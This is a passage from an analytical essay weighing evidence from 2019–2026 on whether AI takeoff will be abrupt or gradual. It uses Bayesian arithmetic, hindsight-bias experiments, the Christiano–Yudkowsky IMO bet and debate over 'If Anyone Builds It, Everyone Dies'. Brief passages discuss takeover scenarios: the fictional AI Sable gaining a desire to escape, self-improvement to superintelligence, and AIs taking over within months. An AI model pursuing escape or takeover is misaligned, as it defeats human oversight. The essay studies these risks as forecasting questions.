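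These ratios leave out the absence of large capability jumps. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 10 per cent chance of a jump worth at least two years of overall AI progress before AI can fully automate AI research. Suppose, as an illustration, that a believer in abrupt takeoff had put the chance of a jump that large between 2019 and 2024 at 30 per cent, and a gradualist had put it at 5 per cent. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each at most about eight months ahead of trend, so no such jump occurred. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4 in favour of gradualism, which lowers a 50 per cent credence in abrupt takeoff to 42 per cent. On these numbers, the absence of jumps is weaker evidence than the revenue.

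If the two kinds of evidence were independent on each view, their likelihood ratios would multiply to about 4, which is the commenter's two bits. Credence in abrupt takeoff would fall from 50 per cent to 20, from 90 to 69, or from 99 to 96. That probably overstates the effect. The belief that a small team could suddenly pull ahead is a reason to expect both large jumps and an early takeoff, so multiplying the ratios would count the same mistake twice.

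### When silence is a consistent defence

The believer in that example could avoid the second update by assigning large jumps the same 5 per cent probability as the gradualist does. But then a sudden leap in 2022 would not have been a reason to believe more strongly in abrupt takeoff. People can consistently defend abrupt takeoff by saying it implies nothing about earlier progress only if they accept this too. Yudkowsky did not accept it when he counted AlphaGo Zero in his favour.

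The same condition applies to economic evidence. Byrnes's reply works for someone who would have been equally unmoved if the AI market had collapsed in 2023, but not for someone who counts a lack of economic effects as support for abrupt takeoff. In a later discussion, for instance, one writer called the surprisingly small impact of very capable AI a win for Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's. A commenter replied that AI revenue was already about 0.4 per cent of American GDP and growing at least threefold a year. Whoever is right about the size of the effect, anyone who treats a small effect as evidence for Yudkowsky's view has to treat a large effect as evidence against it.

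Someone who believes in abrupt takeoff may be unsure how much their theory implies. Suppose they started at 50 per cent and split that credence equally between Christiano's version and a version on which takeoff never starts below $1 trillion. Reaching $100 billion had a probability of one third on Christiano's version and 1 on the late version, which averages to two thirds. The likelihood ratio against abrupt takeoff is therefore 1.5, and their total credence in it falls to 40 per cent, with 30 on the late version and 10 on Christiano's. The late version has gained for now, but only because it ruled out an early takeoff. At the growth rates that You and Bye report, revenue could pass $1 trillion in one to two years, and the late version would then have to start losing credence too.

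## Telling a fair correction from hindsight reinterpretation

Someone who says today that abrupt takeoff never implied anything about early revenue may have always thought so, or may have adjusted the theory to fit recent years. They would say the same thing in either case. Adjusting the theory this way is hindsight reinterpretation, which means restating what a view predicted after learning the result, so that the result appears to fit. People may do this without lying, because they are bad at remembering what they used to expect.

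### Experiments on remembered expectations

In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how strong this effect can be. Students read a short account of the 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, which few of them knew about, and gave probabilities for four possible endings. One group was not told how the conflict ended, and Fischhoff told each of the other four groups that a different ending had occurred.

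| Ending | Average probability from students told nothing | Average probability from students told that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Believing that an outcome had happened made it seem about 15 to 23 points more likely. In a second experiment, Fischhoff told students the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it, and they still rated it too likely. In a third, students who knew the outcome overestimated how likely it had seemed to students who did not know it.

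Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth (1975), in *"I Knew It Would Happen"*, found the same distortion in people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, they asked students how likely various results were. They later asked the students to recall their answers. For results they believed had happened, most students remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had.

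A distortion this large could hide most of the evidence about takeoff. Suppose the probability of smooth progress was 34 per cent under a theory of abrupt takeoff and 68 per cent under gradualism. Someone who started with 50 per cent confidence in abrupt takeoff should drop to 33 per cent after seeing smooth progress. If they now believe the probability under abrupt takeoff had been 57 per cent, a shift like the one for a British victory, they will drop only to 46 per cent.

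The students had no stake in the Gurkha war and no notes to consult. Takeoff theorists have a stake, which may increase the bias, and a written record, which should reduce it. But the record from before 2020 contains few probabilities, so readers, much like the students in the third experiment, must judge what a text implied when they already know what happened. Gradualists can show the same bias by thinking that smooth progress was obvious all along.

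*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) tested two instructions for reducing bias in how people judge evidence. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read about two studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it does not. An earlier experiment had shown that people mostly find fault with the study they dislike and become more convinced of their original view. The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible, and others to ask at each step whether they would have judged the study the same way if it had found the opposite. The first instruction did little, but the second largely removed the bias.

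Yudkowsky's critics ask almost the same question about capability jumps. It works best on a single event, such as EfficientZero, where the opposite result is easy to imagine. It is less reliable for five years of AI progress, which could have gone differently in many ways, because a person can choose the alternative history that makes their reasoning look even-handed.

Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) comes closest to the takeoff case because it compares experts' later confidence with what their own earlier odds implied. Experts on politics and economics estimated how likely their understanding of a situation was to be right. They also estimated how likely certain outcomes were if they were right, and how likely those outcomes were if their most influential rivals were right. By Bayes' rule, these estimates determine how much each outcome should change an expert's confidence.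 Once the outcomes were known, Tetlock asked the experts again how confident they were.

Tetlock found that experts changed their minds too little after their forecasts failed. He called people who draw on many ideas "foxes" and people who explain most things with one big idea "hedgehogs". After a failed forecast, foxes made about 59 per cent of the change that their own odds required, and hedgehogs made about 19 per cent. Under Christiano's revenue formula, a 90 per cent credence in abrupt takeoff would fall to 75 per cent once AI companies earned $100 billion a year. Someone who updated like the average fox would fall only to 81 per cent, and someone who updated like the average hedgehog only to 87 per cent.

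Experts whose forecasts had failed excused them by saying that the conditions for the forecast had not been met, that the event had nearly happened, or that it would still happen later. Such excuses can be true, but experts whose forecasts had succeeded used them much less, even though luck can also make a bad theory look good.

Tetlock also ran a version of the death-penalty experiment on specialists in Soviet history. He asked them to imagine that researchers in the Kremlin archives had found evidence about whether history could have gone differently, for example by avoiding Stalinism. The specialists were tougher on the research when its findings contradicted their views.

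Tetlock could measure the shortfall only because he had collected the odds beforehand. Nobody collected such odds from Yudkowsky, Hanson or Christiano before 2019, so we can't calculate what fraction of the required update any of them made. Tetlock's results do suggest that a theorist with one big idea, on either side, will update too little.

### Predictions, accommodations and old evidence

Philosophers of science disagree about whether a theory deserves more credit for predicting a result than for explaining it afterwards, which they call accommodation. Patrick Maher (1988) gave an example in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One person predicts 100 coin tosses, and the first 99 predictions are correct. Another person watches the first 99 tosses, then writes a list that matches them and adds a prediction for the last. Both lists fit the 99 tosses equally well, but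 most of us would trust only the first person about the last toss, because the successful predictions suggest that this person has some reliable way of knowing how the coin will land.

Peter Lipton argues in *Inference to the Best Explanation* (1991) that people who already know a result can bend a theory to fit it. Someone who makes a prediction cannot do this, because they do not yet know the result. Accommodating a known result is therefore a sign that a theory may be contrived, but does not prove it. If outsiders can inspect the theory and see that nobody strained it to fit, knowing when its author wrote it adds little.

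Bayes' rule shows how much reinterpreting a theory in hindsight can distort an update. Suppose someone gives abrupt takeoff and gradualism a credence of 50 per cent each, and divides the credence in abrupt takeoff equally among five versions that predict different paces of progress before takeoff. The observed pace was certain under one version and impossible under the other four, so its probability under abrupt takeoff as a whole was 20 per cent. Its probability under gradualism was 40 per cent, so credence in abrupt takeoff should fall from 50 to 33 per cent. But if the person now says that the surviving version was the theory all along, they will use 100 per cent instead of 20, and their credence will rise to 71 per cent. This wrongly gives the surviving version a starting credence of 50 per cent, when it had only 10.

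People who learn about the dispute today have a further difficulty, because they already know how the years from 2019 to 2024 went. Clark Glymour described the general problem in *Theory and Evidence* (1980). If a person is certain of some evidence *E*, then P(*E*) = 1, and

P(*H* | *E*) = P(*H* and *E*) / P(*E*) = P(*H*)

So evidence that a person already knows cannot change their credence in anything. Yet scientists often use old evidence. Mercury's orbit shifts by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory can explain. Astronomers had known about the discrepancy for decades when Einstein derived it from general relativity in 1915, and physicists still count it as strong evidence for the theory.

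A common solution is to ask how probable the evidence would have seemed to someone who did not know it. Fischhoff asked people to do this in his second experiment, and they failed. People need outside help, such as forecasts written down at the time. When there are none, they can work out what the theory's stated mechanism implies and ask an opponent to check the reasoning. They also need to decide how much else to disregard. Someone who imagines not knowing about GPT-3 should probably also disregard the essays written to explain it.

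### What a fair correction requires

These findings suggest three requirements for a fair correction. Memory drifts towards what happened, so a person who corrects their view should say what they used to expect, preferably quoting it, and admit how far the result counts against it. They should explain the failed prediction by something others can check separately, since people can adjust a theory to fit any result. And because they chose that explanation after seeing the result, they cannot count the same result as support for their new view. To regain their old confidence, they need a new prediction that could turn out wrong and that their rivals consider less likely than they do.

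In the example with five versions, the miss halved the odds of abrupt takeoff. To bring its probability back to 50 per cent, its defenders need a successful prediction that was twice as probable under the surviving version as under the gradual view. Alternatively, they can accept the lower credence and make no new prediction.

A correction can meet these requirements and still be wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet was responsible and calculated where it should be. In 1846 astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later explained a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit the same way, but the planet he proposed, Vulcan, does not exist. Both explanations were fair corrections to the predictions astronomers had made from Newton's theory, because observers could check them.

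### Fast progress without self-improvement

In 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that reality had turned out to be further from Hanson's position than his own had been. He was unpleasantly surprised that such simple systems could begin to generalise, and that they improved so quickly with more computing power. When he debated Hanson, he had thought fast progress would need recursive self-improvement or something similar. Now he could imagine developers reaching human level, or somewhat above it, just by scaling up a simple system, so he found it more plausible that AI would spend some time at that level before a foom.

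Yudkowsky admits that he got this wrong, and his explanation is easy to check because researchers can compare the designs of successive models and measure how much of the improvement came from size. But describing reality as further to his side leaves out some of the evidence. Simple designs support his view over Hanson's, but fast progress without self-improvement weakens one reason for expecting an abrupt takeoff, because speed is no longer a sign that AI has begun to improve itself. A long stay near human level is also closer to what Christiano expected.

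His revised view is also harder to prove wrong than the old one. In 2008 he thought a self-improving AI would either stall or explode. By 2021 he allowed that AI might first spend a while near human level. Lowering his confidence in a quick passage through human level was a reasonable response to the evidence. But if AI does stay there for a long time, he can't claim to have predicted it, since he only said it had become more plausible.

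### The village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky also revised his claim about the small distance between the village idiot and Einstein. In 2021 Ngo used that claim against him. Ngo expected AI to surpass a village idiot at scientific research before it had general intelligence. If the two men are nearly identical in design, it would be strange for such AI to reach its limit in the narrow gap between them. It should either stay below the village idiot or go past Einstein, and Yudkowsky did not expect it to go past Einstein.

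In Ngo and Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky answered that the gap was "a little broader" than he used to think. Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional standard to beating the world's best player, even with a method that improved with more computing power. But he thought AI was getting faster at crossing such ranges, since Go had taken less time than chess. He also suspected that AI trained by current methods, without much general intelligence, would reach its limit somewhere below the village idiot. Ngo called this "a strong prediction".

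This meets all three requirements because Yudkowsky conceded an error, pointed to a period anyone could look up, and made a claim that later systems could contradict. He was more cautious about particular tests. He did not think GPT-3 was clearly better at advanced science than a village idiot, and he put it far below someone at the 10th percentile of human intelligence. He also said a later version might hold its own in a debate with an economics professor by repeating arguments it had read, without being able to do science.

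Four years later, a user on X wrote that the tiny gap had been completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". He added that crossing it had taken less than 7 per cent of AI's 75-year history, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said this was one of the few subjects on which his peers had offered a clear bet against him, and that he had won the bet.

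The explanation from Go is better than the one from youthful idealism, because nobody can check how idealistic he was. The 7 per cent figure doesn't help much either. It is about five years, which looks short compared with 75 years but is nearly 40 per cent of the time between AlexNet in 2012 and 2025. His original drawing had no units, so we can't tell from it which comparison is right.

In November 2026, Alpöge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Lean and Mathlib communities certified as correct. The proof makes it harder to defend both of Yudkowsky's 2021 positions. If the models behind it have general intelligence, AI needed more than two years, counting from GPT-4o or o1 in 2024, to get from his village idiot to a result of that standard, even with a mathematician guiding it. That is quick by historical standards but slower than many readers of the scale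 expected. If the models lack general intelligence, he was wrong about how far AI could go without it. Yudkowsky could reply that developers added new training methods after 2021, but he would then need to say which of them supplied the general intelligence.

### The dispute over what the scale meant

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who had worked with Yudkowsky at MIRI, welcomed the 2025 admission but thought it was late. He considered the scale the most obvious example of Yudkowsky and his colleagues being wrong about AI. As far as he knew, they had never publicly faced up to it, though the mistake had become clearer over eight years. He wanted Yudkowsky to explain the error, how it affected his other views, and how much time he now expected between levels of intelligence.

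Yudkowsky gave the subject some attention when he conceded to Ngo that the gap is a little broader, but that doesn't show whether he also revised his other views. If he had used a quick passage through the human range as a reason to expect no useful warning, he should have changed his estimate of the warning time too.

Adam Scholl replied that the essay was about something else. He read it as saying that differences between people are small compared with how much more intelligent a mind could be, and no recent AI model contradicts that. Shlegeris agreed and apologised for being sloppy. Yudkowsky then told Shlegeris that he didn't need to take anything back, and that he himself had meant to admit being wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

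Yudkowsky rejected Scholl's reading, which would have spared him the concession. That makes his account more credible than an equally late reinterpretation in his own favour, but it does not prove what he meant in 2008, and the essay from that year gave no timetable. A commenter who had worked at MIRI remembered him claiming that AI would go from being almost useless at intellectual work to overpowering humanity within days, weeks or months. That memory may be accurate, but later events can distort such memories, so Yudkowsky's own comments from 2008, which allowed for some years of development before a critical point, are better evidence.

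Others argued that the scale could still be right about AI that learns differently. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI safety, suggested that language models had risen quickly to roughly human level because developers trained them to imitate text by people. Developers can easily collect ordinary people's writing from the internet, but it is much harder to find enough text that shows how exceptional people think. Progress would therefore slow near the human range even if ordinary and exceptional minds differ little in design. Yudkowsky seemed to have a similar explanation in mind.

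This explanation fits AlphaGo Zero, which did not copy people and passed through the human range within days. But it also implies that progress should slow once models have learned what ordinary text can teach them. Ryan Greenblatt replied that he could see no such slowdown. The length of tasks that models could complete, as measured by METR, had kept growing smoothly through GPT-4 and had if anything grown slightly faster afterwards.

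Ruthenis said that Greenblatt was measuring the wrong thing. He argued that a single training run takes a model from random noise to roughly human level in months, while going further requires researchers to find one improvement after another. In a foom, one run would go all the way to superintelligence. He first offered the shape of models' loss curves as support, then looked them up and withdrew the point. Another participant noticed that the two seemed to agree about the growth but disagreed about what period to use when judging whether it was sudden.

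Progress since 2024 counts against the simple version of the imitation explanation. METR's doubling time has shortened. AI reached the gold standard at the mathematical olympiad in July 2025, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only 16 months later. Developers partly got around the shortage of expert examples by training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Ruthenis had expected such training to be less efficient and less general. He could still be right about judgement, where METR found models weaker, if progress there remains slow because answers are hard to check.

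Ruthenis also still expected the original chart to come true once an AI works more like a human mind. That prediction can't be tested until such an AI exists, so it gives no reason to ignore what has happened so far. To see whether the imitation explanation is fair, its defenders can ask what they would have said if language models had crossed the human range in a week. If they would have counted that as support for the scale, they can't dismiss a slow crossing on the grounds that the models were only imitating people.

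Another commenter distinguished intelligence from knowledge, arguing that developers had found that a fairly unintelligent system can compensate by learning an enormous amount, and that added knowledge raises performance more slowly than added intelligence would. The commenter proposed measuring this lack of intelligence by how many examples a system needs to learn something new, and asked for evidence against the idea. A reply pointed out that people still improve much more than AI after 1,000 games of chess or Go, but that researchers had hardly tried to reduce the number of games because simulated ones are so easy to produce. Game-playing networks are also about 100 times smaller than language models, and larger networks generally learn from fewer examples. The commenter's explanation would fail if developers worked hard on reducing the number of examples AI needs and the gap between AI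 and people disappeared.

One defender of the scale came closer to a new prediction by arguing that the resources used to train the best models of 2025 would be enough to train a superintelligence, using only ideas people could find without help from much more advanced AI. People who forecast by extending trends in computing power would be more surprised by this. But the prediction needs a deadline, because if the first superintelligence uses 1,000 times as much computing power, the defender can still say that a smaller one was possible and nobody built it.

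### A takeoff from a new kind of AI

*Foom & Doom 1*, from 2025, argues that takeoff will be sharp, without relying on language models. It claims that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers have not found yet. Once they find it, the essay expects a much more powerful kind of AI that needs far less computing power to appear suddenly in an unprepared world. It cites the human brain as proof that such a core exists.

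The steady progress of language models does not mean that someone who always held this view predicted wrongly. But the view depends on present methods falling short, so it is riskier than it looks. Every task that language models master makes it less likely that powerful AI needs a new kind of system. If they automated most jobs before anyone found the simple core, the world would not be unprepared for it.

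### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods will kill everyone. The book's online supplement discusses takeoff speed in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* and answers "Probably". Yudkowsky and Soares accept that METR's trend looks smooth, but this doesn't reassure them, because smooth changes can have sudden effects. They repeat Yudkowsky's comparisons with a nuclear chain reaction and with the brains of chimpanzees and humans.

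The authors don't know where the threshold is. They suggest that to cross it, AI might need to be only three or four times larger, about as much as a human brain is larger than a chimpanzee's, or might need a new design and a decade of research. Crossing it might also depend on better long-term memory, or on AI that can build smarter AI.

The supplement's own figures provide a modest test of the suggestion about size. It cites an unofficial estimate that GPT-4 had about 1.8 trillion parameters, over 1,000 times as many as GPT-2. That is five or six successive three- to fourfold increases, none of which started a takeoff. Parameter count is only loosely comparable to brain size, but anyone who thought each increase had a real chance of crossing the threshold should now think the next one somewhat less likely to do so. The longer list of possible thresholds is harder to test because it is compatible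 with almost any history before takeoff.

A footnote adds that progress looks "rather jumpy" from other points of view. AlphaGo shocked people, and language models suddenly became much more useful, even though researchers could later draw smooth graphs of both. The paper's argument does not rely on this view.

The book also tells a story about Sable, an AI built by a company called Galvanic. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* describes the scenario as especially slow among the plausible ones. It says Sable could have improved itself to superintelligence at once, but readers would have found that harder to believe. It compares such leaps to the news of the atomic bomb in August 1945 and the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022. Both examples show that the public can be taken by surprise, which is different from a jump in the technology. The bomb followed years of secret work, and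 ChatGPT followed several generations of language models.

In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, Clara Collier (2025) criticized its authors for failing to update. She wrote that their case depends on a fast takeoff, which the book covers in only two sentences of its introduction and does not defend. If progress is continuous, she argued, developers will get more than one chance to make AI safe. She added that AI had spent plenty of time at levels between the village idiot and Einstein.

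Collier also noticed that the conclusion had stayed the same despite a complete change in the technology. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky expected programmers to design AI by hand, and thought it would end up with goals they did not want. The book reaches the same conclusion from the fact that developers now grow AI through training and do not understand the result. If both kinds of AI are equally likely to have dangerous goals, learning that developers grow AI cannot be evidence for danger, though it can still help readers see how the danger would arise. Using it as evidence would require claiming that AI designed by hand would have been safer.

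Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, defended the book in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He pointed out that Sable becomes vastly superintelligent only after it controls the world, because the authors wanted to show that their argument does not need an intelligence explosion. In his view, developers have only one chance because a failure would be irreversible. He compared this to deflecting an asteroid, where earlier space missions provide useful experience but a miss still kills everyone. Harms also disputed Collier's history. As he remembered it, Yudkowsky had always thought that people did not know how to specify the right goals, by hand or otherwise.

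Collier then agreed that she had been careless to treat an intelligence explosion, a fast takeoff and a sharp discontinuity as the same thing, and that her strongest wording was inaccurate. She kept a narrower objection, that the book's argument requires the first dangerous AI to be radically different from earlier ones. In the story, she wrote, Sable wakes up one night with a new ability and desire to escape. Her correction is also fair, because it withdraws a specific claim and replaces it with one that readers can check against the book.

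One commenter said that Sable's predecessors had similar thoughts and that human engineers had supplied the main advances. OpenAI's models had also gained several major improvements at once, including training on problems with checkable answers and the use of outside tools. The commenter thought Sable's story was stranger than about 80 per cent of plausible futures but was not magic. Collier answered that if Sable merely does more of what earlier models did, developers should be able to learn from those models how to contain it. A more continuous story would be more believable, but it would need a fuller explanation of why those lessons would fail.

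Shlegeris identified the same gap in his review, *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. When he worked with Yudkowsky and Soares, he understood them to be arguing that superintelligence would arrive in a world much like the present, because weaker AI would have changed it little, though he allowed that he might have misunderstood them. He had made that argument himself until he changed his mind about takeoff speeds. The book's argument instead depends on the claim that everyone will still die even if weaker AI changes the world a great deal first, and he thought Yudkowsky and Soares had said almost nothing to support that claim.

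Replacing a premise is legitimate, but the conclusion should stay equally probable only if the new premise is as strong as the old one. Suppose someone thinks disaster is 95 per cent likely after an abrupt takeoff and 60 per cent likely after a gradual one. If their probability of abrupt takeoff falls from 80 to 50 per cent, their probability of disaster should fall from 88 to about 78 per cent. It will stay at 88 only if they also become more pessimistic about gradual takeoff. Someone who says speed makes no difference must think disaster equally likely in both cases.

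*IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence* shows why a critic would deny this. Its author sees a better than 50 per cent chance that a warning from AI will significantly change government policy, but would put it at about 5 per cent if they believed in MIRI's older picture of a foom. They also doubt that AI could conquer humanity if it took a decade to go from human level to clearly superhuman. They think the book IABIED adopts a broader theory than MIRI used to hold, but that many of its conclusions still rely on the older one.

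The philosopher William MacAskill made a similar objection in a comment on *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The reply had called current safety research insufficient, not irrelevant. MacAskill asked how anyone could be so sure of that when researchers may get help from AI close to human level. His best guess was that once AI fully automates AI research, it will make three to five years of progress at 2025's pace in one year. He gave a 10 to 20 per cent chance to something much larger. These forecasts could count against him, because ten years of progress in the first year would be a clear miss.

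Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious on this subject. In their supplement, they call it "decently likely" that an AI will improve itself to superintelligence at unprecedented speed, and say that their main argument does not depend on it. Even if that is right, it means only that their claim that superintelligence would kill everyone can stand without a fast takeoff. It does not change the evidence about takeoff speed. In 2008 Yudkowsky's prediction was "AI go FOOM". The 2025 wording is more cautious, but Yudkowsky and Soares do not connect the change to the smooth progress in between, so readers can't tell whether the two lowered their credence or only softened their language.

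## The same test applied to gradualists

If smooth progress lowers credence in abrupt takeoff, a jump must raise it. Gradualists who cite years of smooth progress as evidence should be able to name a result that would have made them think abrupt takeoff more likely. Christiano accepted this in the argument over EfficientZero, but he gave his probabilities only after seeing the result. He and Yudkowsky both gave odds beforehand in one other case.

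### The Olympiad forecast

In November 2021, a commenter on the takeoff debate mentioned that Metaculus gave AI about an 8 per cent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky doubled that and said "at least 16%". Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, started at 4 per cent. He then went through ten past contests, imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would have done. He thought gold looked possible in two of them, tough but possible in four and unlikely in four. He had underestimated how often solving four of the six problems is enough for gold, so he raised his estimate to 8 per cent.

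Christiano published the terms in February 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. To count, an AI built before the contest had to win gold under the contest's time limits in at least one year from 2022 to 2025. He also gave a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually the sixth under his rules. Yudkowsky gave no figure for that.

Christiano then wrote down how a gold medal would change his mind. He supplied the first two columns of figures in this table, and the last column follows from conservation of expected evidence.

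| Claim | Credence in 2022 | If AI won gold | If it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff will be abrupt | 30% | 50% | 28.3% |
| Transformative AI will arrive by 2040 | 25% | 40% | 23.7% |

The last figure for abrupt takeoff is (30 − 0.08 × 50) / 0.92. The numbers imply that he thought gold had a 13.3 per cent chance if takeoff would be abrupt and a 5.7 per cent chance if it would be gradual. He had therefore committed himself to raising his probability of abrupt takeoff by 20 points if there was a gold and lowering it by less than two points if there wasn't. Few people on either side have been this explicit.

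He also worked out the credit each forecaster would earn. Yudkowsky had given a gold medal twice the probability Christiano had, so that result would earn him one bit, or a factor of two. Without a gold, Christiano would earn about an eighth of a bit, because 0.92/0.84 is about 1.1. These ratios compare the two forecasters, not the two theories of takeoff in the table. A commenter thought that even a gold medal should raise Yudkowsky's standing relative to Christiano's by only about 5 per cent, because neither had spent much effort on the question. Christiano mostly agreed that readers shouldn't simply double Yudkowsky's relative standing.

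### What the gold medals showed

In July 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind each announced that an experimental language model had scored 35 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the minimum for a gold medal. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth (Mowshowitz, *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, 2025). The Independent quoted the Olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirming DeepMind's score, while three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company.

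On the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano had already posted detailed criteria for conceding. For example, a company could grade its own model's proofs if its conclusion looked defensible, but it could not adjust the system after seeing the problems. The market stood at 45 per cent before the results. It later resolved in Yudkowsky's favour, "with Paul confirming", according to a commenter. Yudkowsky has since said he won a clear bet against his peers, apparently this one.

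Yudkowsky therefore gained his factor of two. But Christiano had said he would update less if AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems, which is what happened. By his own standard, the result should have left his credence in abrupt takeoff between 30 and 50 per cent.

Before the results, Christiano said on Manifold that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of his expectations. He had thought that if an AI won gold, it would probably be a traditional theorem prover in a year with a low threshold. Instead, general language models won it in a year when gold required five full solutions. They failed on a hard combinatorics problem, the kind he had thought a language model was very unlikely to solve.

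Epoch AI argued in *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) that the medals were weak evidence of new ability. It used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team, who rated the five problems the models solved at 25 or less and the sixth at 50. A DeepMind model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and the company's specialised system AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Epoch AI thought the real advance was in reliability, since the models wrote five complete proofs with a single submission each.

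Yudkowsky still deserves credit as a forecaster if the problems were easy, because both men knew that difficulty varies and could allow for it. But easy problems do affect what the medals imply about takeoff. As an illustration, Christiano's 8 per cent can be split into the chance of a gold on problems already within AI's reach and the chance of a gold that required a leap. If the easier kind had a 5 per cent chance whether takeoff would be abrupt or gradual, then to match his figures the leap must have had about an 8.3 per cent chance on the abrupt view and a 0.7 per cent chance on the gradual view. An easy gold would then leave his credence in abrupt takeoff at 30 per cent, and a leap would raise it to 83 per cent. The 50 per cent he announced is the average of the two, weighted five to three towards the easy gold. Gradualists can use Epoch AI's argument to discount the medals as evidence,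 but they then have to accept that a leap would have raised their credence well above 50 per cent.

Progress toward the gold medal also looked more fast than sudden. An OpenAI program had solved two Olympiad problems by early 2022, and DeepMind's systems scored 28 points in 2024. The forecasts changed more abruptly than the scores. In July 2021 the median forecast for an AI gold medal was 2043, and a year later it was 2029. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's Olympiad work, predicted in 2021 that AI would score 30 per cent on the much easier MATH benchmark by July 2025, and he thought other forecasters were too optimistic.

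People could also expect an early gold without expecting an abrupt takeoff. One commenter on Christiano's post believed that most deep learning researchers would put the chance above 16 per cent. Another gave it 30 per cent, and the result favours that forecast over Yudkowsky's by almost as large a factor as it favours Yudkowsky's over Christiano's. The outcome is good evidence that Christiano underestimated progress in mathematics, but only modest evidence that he was wrong about the shape of takeoff.

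### Whether AI grows powerful before it changes the economy

Yudkowsky emphasised that he and Christiano had settled on the Olympiad only after he named several events that he thought were more likely under Christiano's view than his own. These included the world economy doubling over any four-year period before the world ends, and a developer spending $10 trillion on training a single model. Christiano did not expect the training run to happen before the dangers of AI had reached a crisis, but he was happy to bet on growth. In a comment under the same post, he gave a 25 per cent chance of four consecutive years before 2045 with growth above 10 per cent, driven by automation.

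Yudkowsky could win that bet before the world ended. He would win if output grew by 50 per cent in one year after growing by less than 10 per cent the year before, or if it became clear that AIs doing AI research would bring about a singularity before four years of rapid growth could pass. Christiano now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. That prospect isn't yet clear enough to meet his terms, but gradualists who become confident of such a date should concede the bet.

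Some people already think events support Yudkowsky's view on this question. In one online discussion, a participant offered to bet at 2:1 that the central predictions of *Takeoff speeds* would turn out false. Developers were scaling up AI much faster than it was producing economic value, and the participant expected automated research to widen the gap. But they also found the smoothness of AI progress so far "mildly surprising", a small concession to the gradualists.

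Yudkowsky gave a reason for such a gap in his 2021 conversation with Christiano. AlphaFold 2 was good enough to replace other ways of finding protein shapes, but it had hardly affected the world. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, and most of the remaining time went on bureaucracy. Better AI doesn't remove such a delay until it can get around the bureaucracy.

Productivity figures fit this picture so far. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reports that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, a rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. Christiano's four-year doubling requires world output to grow by about 19 per cent a year.

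Gradualists can reply that takeoff has not begun. If powerful AI is still decades away, both sides would expect an ordinary economy in 2026. A participant in another discussion used the same point against gradualists, arguing that there has been little chance to observe evidence that takeoff will be slow. Someone answered that takeoff had begun, because AI was already making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The first participant replied that the world was clearly not yet transformed, so a takeoff that had already begun, or would soon be over, was of the kind Christiano calls fast.

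The argument is sound, and it implies that each year of ordinary growth makes it harder to expect a takeoff that is both gradual and early. If the first one-year doubling of world output starts at the end of 2030, output would have to grow by 19 per cent a year from 2027 to 2030 for takeoff to count as gradual. If the doubling starts at the end of 2028, the four years before it include 2025 and 2026, when growth was roughly 3 per cent a year, so output would have to grow by 37 per cent in both 2027 and 2028. If it starts at the end of 2027, output would have to grow by 83 per cent in 2027 alone.

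Rapid growth in AI revenue supported gradualism in Christiano's 2023 calculation, but it could also make takeoff abrupt on his measure of world output. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of an economy with a tiny AI-driven part and an ordinary part growing by 3 per cent a year.

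| Yearly growth of the AI-driven part | Rise in total output over the four years before the first one-year doubling | Takeoff on Christiano's measure |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2-fold | 102% | Gradual, barely |
| 4.7-fold | 53% | Abrupt |
| 8-fold | 31% | Abrupt |

Revenue is not the same as output, and these rates will probably fall as the industry gets larger. If they don't, AI revenue could grow smoothly and exponentially to trillions of dollars, and the wider economy could still have less than four years' warning. Gradualists would then have been right that weaker AI becomes valuable first, but wrong about how long people would have to respond.

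Gradualists therefore need to say which economic prediction they are defending. Their prediction about revenue has done well, but their prediction about world output has not yet been borne out. They can still say that AI has not reached the stage their theory describes, but a believer in abrupt takeoff can say the same about smooth test scores. Anyone who accepts one of these excuses has to consider the other.

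### The accelerations of 2026

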